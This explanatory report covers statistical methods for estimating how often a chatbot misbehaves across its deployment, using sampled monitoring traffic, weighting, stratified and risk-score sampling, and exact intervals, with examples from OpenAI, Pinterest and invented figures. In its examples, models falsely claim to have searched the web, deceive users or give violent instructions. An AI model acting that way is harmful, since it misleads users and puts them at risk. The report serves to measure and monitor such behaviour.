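# Estimating how an AI system behaves across all its use from a sample of evaluations or monitored traffic

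## What is estimated, and from what sample

A large AI service, such as a chatbot, produces far more replies than people could read, so developers and outside evaluators inspect a sample. They count how often it contains some behaviour, such as giving instructions for violence or falsely claiming to have searched the web. From that count, they estimate how often the behaviour occurs across all the system's replies. Pollsters and factory inspectors reason in much the same way, but AI systems add difficulties because the behaviour is often very rare and another AI model usually does the counting.

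This report uses an invented example throughout. A chat service produces 1 billion assistant turns a month, where a turn is one reply by the model in a conversation. The company samples 40,000 conversations of five turns each, or 200,000 turns, and runs a grader on all of them. The grader is a language model or classifier that decides whether a turn shows the behaviour. It flags 120 turns, or 60 per 100,000. At that rate, it would flag 600,000 of the month's 1 billion turns.

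The arithmetic is correct, but whether 600,000 is close to the truth depends on assumptions that the 120 flags cannot test. The company must have picked the conversations at random, and the grader must have made no mistakes, or mistakes that cancelled out. The 20% of turns that cannot be sampled, perhaps because of users' privacy settings, must resemble the rest. Anyone who uses the figure for next month also assumes that next month will be like this one. Small departures from these assumptions matter a good deal because each flagged turn in the sample represents 5,000 turns in the month. If the grader wrongly flagged just 12 harmless turns, it added 60,000 to the estimate.

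### Population, frame and unit

The *target population* is all the behaviour that a claim is about, which here is the month's 1 billion turns. The *sampling frame* is the part of it that the company can draw from, which is 800 million turns. Of the 600,000, about 480,000 is an estimate for the frame, and the other 120,000 is an assumption about the 200 million turns that nobody could look at. Real frames have such gaps too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew on ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI but left out several kinds of traffic, and they wrote that their rates best represent the filtered traffic that remained.

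The *unit* is whatever gets counted (a turn, a conversation, a user, a task), and the *rate* is the share of units that show the behaviour, usually given per 100,000. Changing the unit can change the rate several-fold even when the flags stay the same. The 120 flags in 200,000 turns give a rate of 60 per 100,000 turns. If each flagged turn is in a different conversation, 120 of the 40,000 conversations show the behaviour, or 300 per 100,000, and a company could truthfully publish either rate. If the flags instead come from 24 conversations in which all five replies were flagged, the conversation rate is also 60 per 100,000.

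Counting by user is even harder. The company has to know which conversations belong to the same person, and a user whose one sampled conversation was harmless may have encountered the behaviour in another that wasn't sampled.

### Rate, total and the chance of at least one

People often slide between three quantities that answer different questions. Write $p$ for the rate per turn and $N$ for the number of turns.

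The rate $p$ is suited to comparing two models, or the same model in two different months. The total, $Np$, is suited to estimating how many people a behaviour reaches or how many reviewers a company needs. The two can move in opposite directions. If a service halves its rate of bad replies while its traffic triples, it produces 50% more bad replies than before.

Then there is the chance of at least one event in $n$ turns. If every turn carries the same chance, independently of the others, it is

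$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At the invented service's rate of 60 per 100,000, a user who receives 100 replies a month has a 5.8% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and a user who receives 1,000 has a 45% chance. These figures assume that bad replies occur independently of one another. If they cluster among a few users, the same monthly total reaches a smaller share of users.

The chance of at least one occurrence across the whole service is the number that matters for a behaviour that would be a disaster if it happened once. It is useless for a common behaviour, because it is practically 100%. If a service handles a billion turns a month and a failure occurs at a rate of one in a billion turns, the expected total is one a month. The chance of at least one is 63% in a given month and over 99.99% in a year. For a failure ten times rarer, the chances are still about 10% and 70%, although both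 failures would appear as zero in a table of rates per 100,000.

The same formula applies to the sample, with a much smaller $n$. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing such a failure. The invented service, with 200 million conversations a month, would produce about 20 of them each month.

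### Tests and real traffic

So far the sample has come from real use, and checking replies to real users is called *monitoring*. Much of the published evidence about AI behaviour comes instead from *evaluation*, in which a tester chooses the prompts, and testers mostly choose difficult ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that evaluations have usually combined two aims, stress-testing a model in situations that hardly ever arise and learning how often it will misbehave in use. Hard prompts suit the first aim, because a tester could run thousands of trials on ordinary prompts without seeing any misbehaviour.

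For the second aim they give the wrong number, and it helps to write down why. Let $h$ be the share of real turns that resemble the hard prompts, $f_h$ the failure rate on those, and $f_o$ the failure rate on everything else. The rate in deployment (that is, in real use) is

$$p = h f_h + (1-h) f_o.$$

A hard test measures only $f_h$ in that equation. Suppose that 1 turn in 10,000 in the invented service resembles the test prompts, and that the model fails on 20% of those turns. They then contribute 2 failures per 100,000 turns overall. If the overall rate is 60 per 100,000, the other 58 come from kinds of requests that the tester never tried.

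Williams and colleagues supply real numbers for both sides. For GPT-5.4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, they set the rates in production traffic beside the results of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Here are six of their categories, with the test results converted to the same scale:

| Category | Real traffic, per 100,000 turns | Hard prompts, failures per 100,000 | Hard prompts ÷ real traffic |
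|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6,700 | about 60 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21,000 | about 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5,700 | about 150 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 16,900 | about 1,200 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1,300 | about 350 |

The last column runs from 60 to 1,200 and includes a zero, so dividing every test result by the same number would not give a usable deployment rate. The test results also rank the categories in the wrong order. The model failed on violence prompts more than twice as often as on sexual-content prompts, but in real traffic sexual content was eight times as common as violence. Test and traffic rates can also change in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on hard sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

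Making the prompts more realistic does not solve this problem if the tester still decides how many of each kind to include. In 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models, using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users write. Transluce decided in advance that the simulated users would be in crisis. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, also from 2026, has 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies. Its developers warn that the mix of topics does not match real frequencies in ChatGPT, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Results of this kind can be very informative about what a model does once somebody is in crisis, but estimating how often that happens requires data from real traffic.

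### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives a rate per user and a rate per message for each of three kinds of distress. The best-known pair concerns suicide. In a given week, around 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

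The user figure is three times the message figure, but the two differ in definition as well as unit. Part of the gap comes from the unit, because a user sends many messages in a week and needs only one relevant conversation to count. The user figure is therefore again the chance of at least one. The message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user figure leaves out. Applying the narrower definition to messages could only lower the 0.05%, so on matched definitions the gap would be at least threefold.

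The figures for emotional attachment to ChatGPT are easier to compare because OpenAI words them alike. They are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, a factor of five. This factor can be used to estimate how concentrated the messages are. If users send an average of $m$ messages a week, those in the 0.15% send about $m/5$ messages of this kind each, which would be four at 20 messages a week (a number picked for illustration). For psychosis and mania, the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The apparent factor is seven, but the 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding, and the true factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 15.

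These six numbers describe what users wrote or showed signs of, not how the model behaved. A conversation counts whether ChatGPT answered it well or badly. For the model's behavior, OpenAI reported a relative change, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies about self-harm and suicide that did not fully meet its standards. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

An outsider cannot calculate a rate of model failure from the figures in OpenAI's post. In that post, the new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of a set of hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. Applying the remaining 9% to the 0.05% figure would give 4.5 bad replies per 100,000 messages. But that calculation repeats the mistake of the previous section's table in reverse, because OpenAI picked those conversations for their likelihood of producing bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates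 are "not representative of average production traffic." Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* repeats a caution from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

News reports converted OpenAI's user rates into numbers of people. ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported 1.2 million people a week, which is 0.15% of 800 million users. It took the 800 million from a separate announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) attributed the user count to OpenAI's post, which does not contain one. Platformer multiplied all three rates by the number of users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy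 attachment and 1.2 million with suicidal plans.

This step from a rate to a total is reasonable because both cover the same unit (people who use ChatGPT in a week) and the same month. Adding Platformer's figures together to get nearly 3 million would count some people more than once, because OpenAI notes that some users fall into more than one category. The total can be no more accurate than the rate. OpenAI called its estimates an initial analysis and wrote that they "may change materially" as its definitions, measurement methods and users' behaviour change. It added that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can shift the reported numbers significantly, and that its detection system will produce some false alarms if it is to catch a useful share of real cases.

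Even so, the rate has been used beyond the month it describes. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to a newer count of 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week. It cautioned that the user count might not be accurate, but the rate was older and needed a caveat at least as much. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and the same method would now give 1.8 million.

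That figure rests on the assumption that the 400 million additional users show signs of suicidal planning as often as the first 800 million did. If the original users kept their rate and the additional ones had half of it, the total would be 1.5 million. If the additional users had double the rate, it would be 2.4 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these is right, and the original users' rate may also have changed. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, an older model, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported, and how a model replies may well affect what people tell it. OpenAI also cautioned in the 2025 post that its later measurements might not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, so even a new official rate would not by itself show whether distress among users had risen or fallen. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related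 work* (2026), published that February, gave a new user count and described new safeguards and evaluation methods, but it did not include a new rate.

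## Drawing the sample and weighting it back to the whole

The simplest way to choose which logged turns to examine is uniform sampling, which gives every turn in the frame the same chance of selection. The share of cases in a uniform sample is an *unbiased* estimate of the share in the frame. The estimate from any one sample may be too high or too low, but the average over all the samples the company could have drawn is the true share. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns from ChatGPT traffic this way.

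It matters what the sample is uniform over. In a public dataset on the use of ChatGPT between July 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI sampled uniformly over messages. For an earlier paper it had sampled conversations and then picked one message from each, and it reports that some shares differ as a result. The gap can be large. Suppose that nine conversations in ten have two turns and the tenth has 50. The long conversations then contain 74% of all turns, but a sample of one turn per conversation would take only 10% of its turns from them. A model that tends to go wrong late in long conversations would look much better than it is. (The invented service avoids this problem because all its conversations have five turns.)

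Uniform sampling requires many labels when the behaviour is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many are needed for the estimate to fall within 20% of the true rate 95% of the time. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 items requires 9,508 labels, and one that occurs once in 1,000 requires 95,941. At the invented service's rate of 60 per 100,000, the same formula gives about 160,000. An automated grader can label that many turns, but a human reviewer who needed a minute for each would take about 2,700 hours, and more than 99.9% of the turns would be harmless.

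### Unequal chances and how to undo them

Reviewers can label fewer examples by sampling more often where they expect trouble, but the sample then no longer resembles the traffic. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of a survey of job openings that picks large firms more often than small ones, so the plain sample average is too high. Dividing each observation by its chance of selection corrects for this.

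Let $y_i$ be 1 if turn $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the turn ends up in the sample $S$. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two American statisticians published in 1952, estimates the total number of cases as

$$\hat T_{HT}=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A case that had a 1 in 800 chance of selection counts as 800 cases. That number, $1/\pi_i$, is its *weight*.

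To see why the division removes the bias, write the same sum over the whole frame, with $I_i$ equal to 1 for turns in the sample and 0 for all others:

$$\hat T_{HT}=\sum_{i}I_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Only $I_i$ is random, and its average value is $\pi_i$, so turn $i$ contributes $\pi_i\times y_i/\pi_i=y_i$ on average. The sum of all the $y_i$ is the true total, so the estimate is unbiased even if the selection probabilities are poorly chosen, though a poor choice makes it noisy.

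The argument requires every $\pi_i$ to be known and above zero. If a turn has no chance of selection, its $I_i$ is always 0, and weighting the other turns can't make up for its absence. If a turn's chance of selection is unknown, we can't divide by it. For example, nobody knows what chance a given turn had of being included in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Williams and colleagues found that, for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, these prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for running the new model on a uniform sample of real conversations.

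Results from targeted samples can still be useful if nobody generalizes them beyond the sample. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for psychological risk factors in chatbot replies, compared automated labels with 2,959 labels by a human annotator and found 92.4% agreement. The annotated replies were selected to include enough rare cases, and the paper claims the 92.4% only for that selection.

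A related formula, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, covers samples that the company draws one turn at a time, putting each turn back afterwards. If turn $i$ has probability $p_i$ of coming up on each of $m$ draws, the estimate is

$$\hat T_{HH}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{y_{k_j}}{p_{k_j}},$$

where $k_j$ is the turn that came up on draw $j$. Every single draw gives an unbiased estimate of the total, for the same reason as before, and averaging $m$ of them keeps it unbiased. If the sample is tiny compared with the frame, hardly any turn comes up twice, $\pi_i$ is close to $mp_i$, and the two estimators practically agree.

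The Hansen-Hurwitz version has a simple variance. For a yes-or-no behaviour with $T$ true cases, the general formula in the online textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T_{HH})=\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{\text{cases}}\frac{1}{p_i}-T^2\right).$$

Each case adds $1/p_i$ to the sum, so a few cases with very small chances of selection can outweigh thousands with high chances. This is the main danger in every design that deliberately oversamples suspicious turns.

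### Two strata on the invented service

Stratified sampling divides the frame into groups, called strata, and samples each group uniformly at its own rate. Meta uses it on Facebook and Instagram to estimate what share of content views go to posts that break its rules. If views of such posts were more common in Groups than in Feed, for example, Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

Suppose the invented service runs a classifier that needs little compute over the 800 million turns it can sample, and marks the top-scoring 1% as high-risk. Human reviewers then label 10,000 turns from the high-risk stratum and 10,000 from the stratum containing the rest.

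| Stratum | Turns | Labelled | Cases found | Turns per label | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 8 million | 10,000 | 300 | 800 | 240,000 |
| All others | 792 million | 10,000 | 2 | 79,200 | 158,400 |

The weighted total is about 398,000 cases, or 50 per 100,000 turns. Without the weights, applying the rate of 302 cases in 20,000 labels to the whole frame would give 12 million, 30 times too many.

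The estimate is weakest in the bottom row, where two cases account for 40% of the total. If the reviewers had found one, the total would be 319,000, and if they had found four, it would be 557,000. The 95% interval is about 19,000 to 572,000 for the low-risk stratum alone, compared with 213,000 to 267,000 for the high-risk stratum. The grader's flags in the earlier sample projected to 480,000 for the same 800 million turns. The estimate from human labels is too uncertain to establish whether the grader overcounts.

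A uniform sample of 20,000 turns would have contained about ten cases. The stratified one contained 302, but the standard error of the total falls only from about 126,000 to 113,000. The even split is largely to blame. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the split that minimises the variance, which gives stratum $h$ a number of labels

$$n_h\propto N_h\sigma_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of turns in the stratum and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of the labels within it, here $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ for a case rate $p_h$. For the high-risk stratum the product is 8 million × 0.17, or about 1.4 million. For the rest it is 792 million × 0.014, or about 11.2 million. So 89% of the labels should go to the low-risk turns. That would bring the standard error down to about 89,000, which a uniform sample could match only with 40,000 labels.

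To estimate the total number of bad replies, reviewers should spend most of their time on turns that are almost all harmless, because most of the uncertainty about the total comes from those turns. This may seem odd, since they would find more bad replies by looking elsewhere.

Nobody knows $\sigma_h$ before labelling, so Wei and colleagues recommend a pilot in which reviewers label a few items per stratum and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary case and one imaginary non-case to each stratum, so that a stratum whose pilot found nothing still gets some labels. In simulations on 1.7 million comments from news sites, with strata based on a toxicity score, the best choices of strata and allocation saved up to half the labels, and the worst did no better than uniform sampling. On six Reddit forums they estimated savings of 15% to 42%, even though their classifier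 was trained on a different forum. A poor classifier makes sampling less efficient but cannot bias the estimate, as long as humans decide the final labels.

Stratification also reduces the number of labels needed when the items are test questions for language models. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a cheaper model answer each benchmark question ten times, then sorted the questions into five strata by how much the ten answers disagreed. Their approximation to Neyman's rule needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. On one benchmark, it cut the mean squared error to 84% of the uniform figure, compared with 91% for an equal split and 83% for an allocation that used the true standard deviations. Those questions have definite right answers, and models get many of them wrong. Misbehaviour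 that occurs 50 times per 100,000 is harder to estimate, and the savings may not be the same.

### Sampling in proportion to a risk score

A company can also select each item with probability proportional to its score, without forming strata. This uses more of the information in the score, but low-scoring items can distort the estimate more because any that are selected get large weights. Liu and colleagues tried two versions with individual weights, and neither beat uniform sampling. The cheaper model often had high confidence on questions where the tested model did not, so those questions had small chances of selection and very large weights.

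Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has nevertheless run a system of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works. For each policy, it estimates the share of the day's views that went to violating content. If item $j$ had $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the target is

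$$\theta=\frac{\sum_j C_jY_j}{\sum_j C_j}.$$

Pinterest's safety models supply a risk score $s_j$ for each item. The system combines views and score into a priority,

$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\varepsilon).$$

Items with a high priority are more likely to be selected, so they get a smaller weight in the estimate. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and score affect priority; Pinterest uses 1 for both. The floor $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number that gives items with a score of zero some chance of selection. Items not yet scored get a substitute score, such as the day's median.

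The system then has to draw $m$ items from a stream of tens of millions without holding them all in memory. It does this by weighted reservoir sampling. Each item gets a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 and a key

$$\kappa_j=-\frac{\log U_j}{w_j},$$

and the system keeps the $m$ items with the smallest keys. One can picture the keys as arrival times in a race for $m$ places, where items with a high priority tend to arrive early. The system also stores the largest key that won a place, $\tau$, because an item's chance of selection was approximately $1-\exp(-w_j\tau)$.

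A language model that can read both images and text labels the selected items, following a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. (What its mistakes do to the estimate is a separate problem, which Dobi and colleagues also analyse.) The risk score has no influence on the label. The estimate is the ratio

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i C_iY_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i},$$

where the top estimates violating views and the bottom estimates all views, both up to the same factor. A ratio of two estimates has a slight bias in small samples, which fades as the sample grows. With both exponents at 1, $p_i$ is proportional to $C_i(s_i+\varepsilon)$, so the view counts cancel and each item's weight is simply proportional to $1/(s_i+\varepsilon)$. A violation that scored 0.01 therefore counts about 90 times as much as one that scored 0.9.

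Pinterest can use one sample for many breakdowns without new labels. For every sampled item, it records how many views came from each country or each part of the app. To estimate prevalence in one country, it replaces $C_i$ in the ratio with the item's views from that country and keeps the same labels and selection probabilities. If the logs already contain the country's exact total views, only the violating views need estimating. However, a small country may have very few violations in the sample.

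### Effective sample size and tuning

Unequal weights usually make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Pinterest tracks this with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish. If $a_i$ is the weight of sampled item $i$ (at Pinterest, $C_i/p_i$), the effective sample size is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $m$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one item has nearly all the weight. For the invented service, with 10,000 weights of 800 and 10,000 of 79,200, it is about 10,200. Dividing the 20,000 labels by this number gives a *design effect* of nearly 2, which means the weights make the variance nearly twice that of a simple random sample of the same size.

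But the stratified sample did slightly better than a uniform one of the same size. Kish's formula doesn't reflect this because it uses the weights and not the labels. Its effective sample size of 10,200 is correct for a behaviour that is equally common in both strata, because sampling by a score unrelated to the behaviour only adds noise. For the behaviour that the classifier does help to find, the 20,000 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 25,000 uniformly sampled ones would.

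Dobi and colleagues therefore monitor both the effective sample size and the number of violations found. For a new policy, they first decide the smallest weekly change they need to detect, make a rough guess $\theta_0$ at the prevalence, and calculate the largest allowable half-width $h$ for the daily 95% interval. The sample needs an effective size of about $1.96^2\,\theta_0/h^2$. For a prevalence of 0.1% and a half-width one fifth as large, this is about 96,000, in line with the figure from Wei and colleagues.

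Pinterest then runs a pilot for a few days with $\gamma=0$, which ignores the score, and with $\gamma=1$. It then raises $\gamma$ only enough to find the violations it needs, and stops if the effective sample size would fall below the target. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from week to week. The planning formula treats the days as independent, so Pinterest calls its result a best case and checks it against past data.

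To test how heavily sampling can rely on the score, they simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 at each setting of $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, about as much as 3.4 times as many labels would have. At $\gamma=2$ the interval narrowed by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the draws. At $\gamma=4$ violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma=1$ because a few very large weights dominated every estimate.

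They also made the scores worse to imitate an outdated safety model. In the severe version, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it cannot be the only warning.

Even then, the average violation scored 0.5, against 0.29 for the average harmless item. The simulation contains no type of violation that the safety model misses completely. Such items would have scores near the minimum, so the sample would nearly always leave them out, and on the rare day when it included one, the estimate would jump. The formula would still be unbiased over many repeated samples, but any single day's estimate could be far from the true value.

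In production, sampling high-scoring items more often raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. These factors overstate the gain in precision if many violations have low scores. For example, the invented service's sample had 30 times as many cases as a uniform one, but its standard error was only about 10% smaller.

### From content views to AI turns

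The sampling and weighting formulas and the reservoir method apply to AI turns without change, but they reduce labelling by less. One label covers every view of an image seen a million times, whereas a chatbot's reply usually has one reader. With one reader per reply, the view count $C_j$ is 1 for every turn, the exponent $\nu$ has no effect, and only the risk score can reduce the amount of labelling needed.

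Pinterest also gets its scores from safety models that it runs anyway. A chat company may have similar classifiers for violence or self-harm, but it might have to build one for a behaviour such as falsely claiming to have searched the web, and then run it over 800 million turns. A new kind of misbehaviour would have no score. Labelling is also slower for chat, because a reviewer often has to read the earlier conversation to judge one reply.

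The choice of sample also depends on how many behaviours are tracked. Williams and colleagues followed 20 categories, and a sample that favours turns likely to contain violence may be poor for estimating deception. *Unequal probability sampling* calls this a major problem for surveys with many purposes and says statisticians generally prefer stratification for them. Stratification is safer if each stratum's share of the labels is close to its share of the traffic. The invented service's even split would waste half the value of the labels for estimating a behaviour unrelated to the score. Pinterest avoids the problem by configuring sampling separately for each policy. A chat company could do the same, or it could add a uniform sample to cover behaviours that have no score.

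Dividing by a known probability also works when sampling the replies themselves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often.

### Flagged traffic and user reports

Many companies already have a pile of suspicious conversations, which their filters flagged or their users reported. Reviewing a random part of the pile shows what share of the flags are correct, a quantity known as *precision*. To get the total number of cases, one also needs the grader's *recall*, the share of true cases that it flags:

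$$\text{total cases}=\frac{\text{flags}\times\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Reviewing only the cases a filter flagged cannot measure its recall, because the cases it missed are not among them. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a simple keyword filter for news comments. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which roughly 33,000 were toxic, but the whole collection contained about 100,000 toxic comments. Reviewing every removed comment would not have revealed the other 67,000. The filter classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly, mostly because so few comments are toxic.

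Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) likewise says that the company found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, but that this figure "doesn’t tell us what we are missing."

User reports add another layer of selection because someone has to notice a problem and want to report it. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports, and they note that some users don't report content they were looking for. This problem is probably worse for chatbots. Someone who asked for instructions for violence and got them has no reason to complain, and someone who was told about a web search that never happened may not know it didn't happen. Reports may double in a month because the behaviour doubled or because the company made the report button easier to find.

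Estimating how many cases were missed requires a random sample of the traffic that nobody flagged or reported. Suppose the invented service had flagged its 8 million high-risk turns. Those turns alone would give 240,000 cases but wouldn't show how many there were in total. Based on the 10,000 labels from the remaining turns, recall (the share of all cases that were flagged) is about 60%. But those labels include only two cases, so recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

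## Few events, no events and events that cluster

The two cases that reviewers found among 10,000 low-risk turns led to an interval from 19,000 to 572,000 cases a month. With counts that small, the usual margin of error breaks down. It relies on a normal approximation and puts the 95% interval for a rate at

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the $n$ sampled turns that show the behaviour. For the invented service's 120 flags in 200,000 turns, this gives 49 to 71 per 100,000, which is fine. For a behaviour with no flags it gives an interval from zero to zero, as if the sample had proved that the behaviour never happens.

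The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, works backwards from the count. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a sample would contain so few cases only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which a sample would contain so many only 2.5% of the time. For $k$ cases in $n$ turns, they solve

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom nj p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

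If there are no cases, the lower limit is simply zero. Here are both intervals for a sample of 200,000 turns, as rates per 100,000:

| Cases in the sample | Estimated rate | Normal interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.4 to 2.4 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.9 to 8.1 | 2.4 to 9.2 |
| 120 | 60 | 49 to 71 | 50 to 72 |

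The choice of interval hardly matters with 120 cases, but with one or two, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates and its upper end is too low. The low upper end is the more dangerous error in a safety claim.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates to measure how often such intervals contain the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. They recommend the Wilson interval (a corrected approximation) or a Bayesian interval instead, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

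Their full title warns against the normal approximation below "a few hundred datapoints", but for rare behaviour the number of cases matters more than the number of turns. If a behaviour occurs on average once in every 200,000 turns, the normal interval from a sample of that size misses the true rate 37% of the time, almost always because the sample contains no cases. The exact interval's extra width is easier to defend here than in a ranking of models, because the interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is.

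### What zero cases rule out

When a sample contains no cases, the useful question is how high the rate could still be. At a rate of $p$, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent turns is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

This is the *rule of three*. Zero cases in 100,000 turns still allow a rate of 3 per 100,000, or 30,000 cases a month in a billion turns. (The exact interval in the table is slightly higher, at 3.7 divided by $n$, because it reserves 2.5% for each end. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.)

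The same formula gives the sample size needed to see a behaviour at all. A failure that occurs once in 10 million turns needs about 30 million sampled turns, 150 times the invented sample, for a 95% chance of one sighting. After one sighting in 30 million turns, the rate could still be anywhere from one in 5.4 million to one in 1.2 billion. Estimating it to within 20% would take about 960 million turns, more than the 800 million the company can sample in a month. Estimates for behaviour this rare have to use something other than a plain count.

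In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the rule to about 100,000 public conversations in which they had OpenAI models write new replies. They say the sample allows estimates of rates as low as 0.001%, which corresponds to one event, and that a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one event. The second figure is the better guide, because a behaviour with a true rate of 0.001% would be missing from 37% of such samples, and a single sighting is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

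The 95% also applies to only one behaviour at a time. If a company checks 20 behaviours, finds none of them, and wants to be 95% sure that all 20 bounds hold, it can allow each bound only a 0.25% chance of error. This doubles each bound, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6.

### Jeffreys smoothing

Sometimes a company needs a single number for a behaviour it has not seen, and zero causes trouble. Nobody can say by what factor a rate rose from zero. A forecast of zero also fails without limit under a logarithmic scoring rule if the behaviour then occurs once. Williams and colleagues needed both ratios and logarithms to compare their forecasts with real traffic, so they replaced the plain share $K/N$ with

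$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}.$$

This is *Jeffreys smoothing*, which is equivalent to adding half a case and half a non-case to the data. The result is the Bayesian posterior mean of the rate, given a Beta prior with both parameters equal to ½.

With 120 cases in 200,000 turns, smoothing changes the rate from 60 to 60.2 per 100,000. With no cases, the smoothed rate depends entirely on the sample size. It is 5 per 100,000 for 10,000 turns, 0.25 for 200,000 and 0.07 for 700,000. If a company graded 200,000 turns of one model and 700,000 of the next and found no cases in either, the rate would appear to fall by a factor of 3.5.

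Smoothing can't supply information that the sample lacks, either. OpenAI's hard test prompts had produced no extremism failures in three earlier models. Smoothing made it possible to fit a forecast for GPT-5.4 to those zeros, but the forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, while the rate in real traffic was 4.6 per 100,000.

Bayesian upper bounds have a similar weakness, because they depend on the choice of prior. If the sample contains no cases, the 95% bound is 3 divided by $n$ under the uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the same as the rule of three, but only 1.9 divided by $n$ under the Jeffreys prior. Anyone who publishes such a bound should say which prior it uses.

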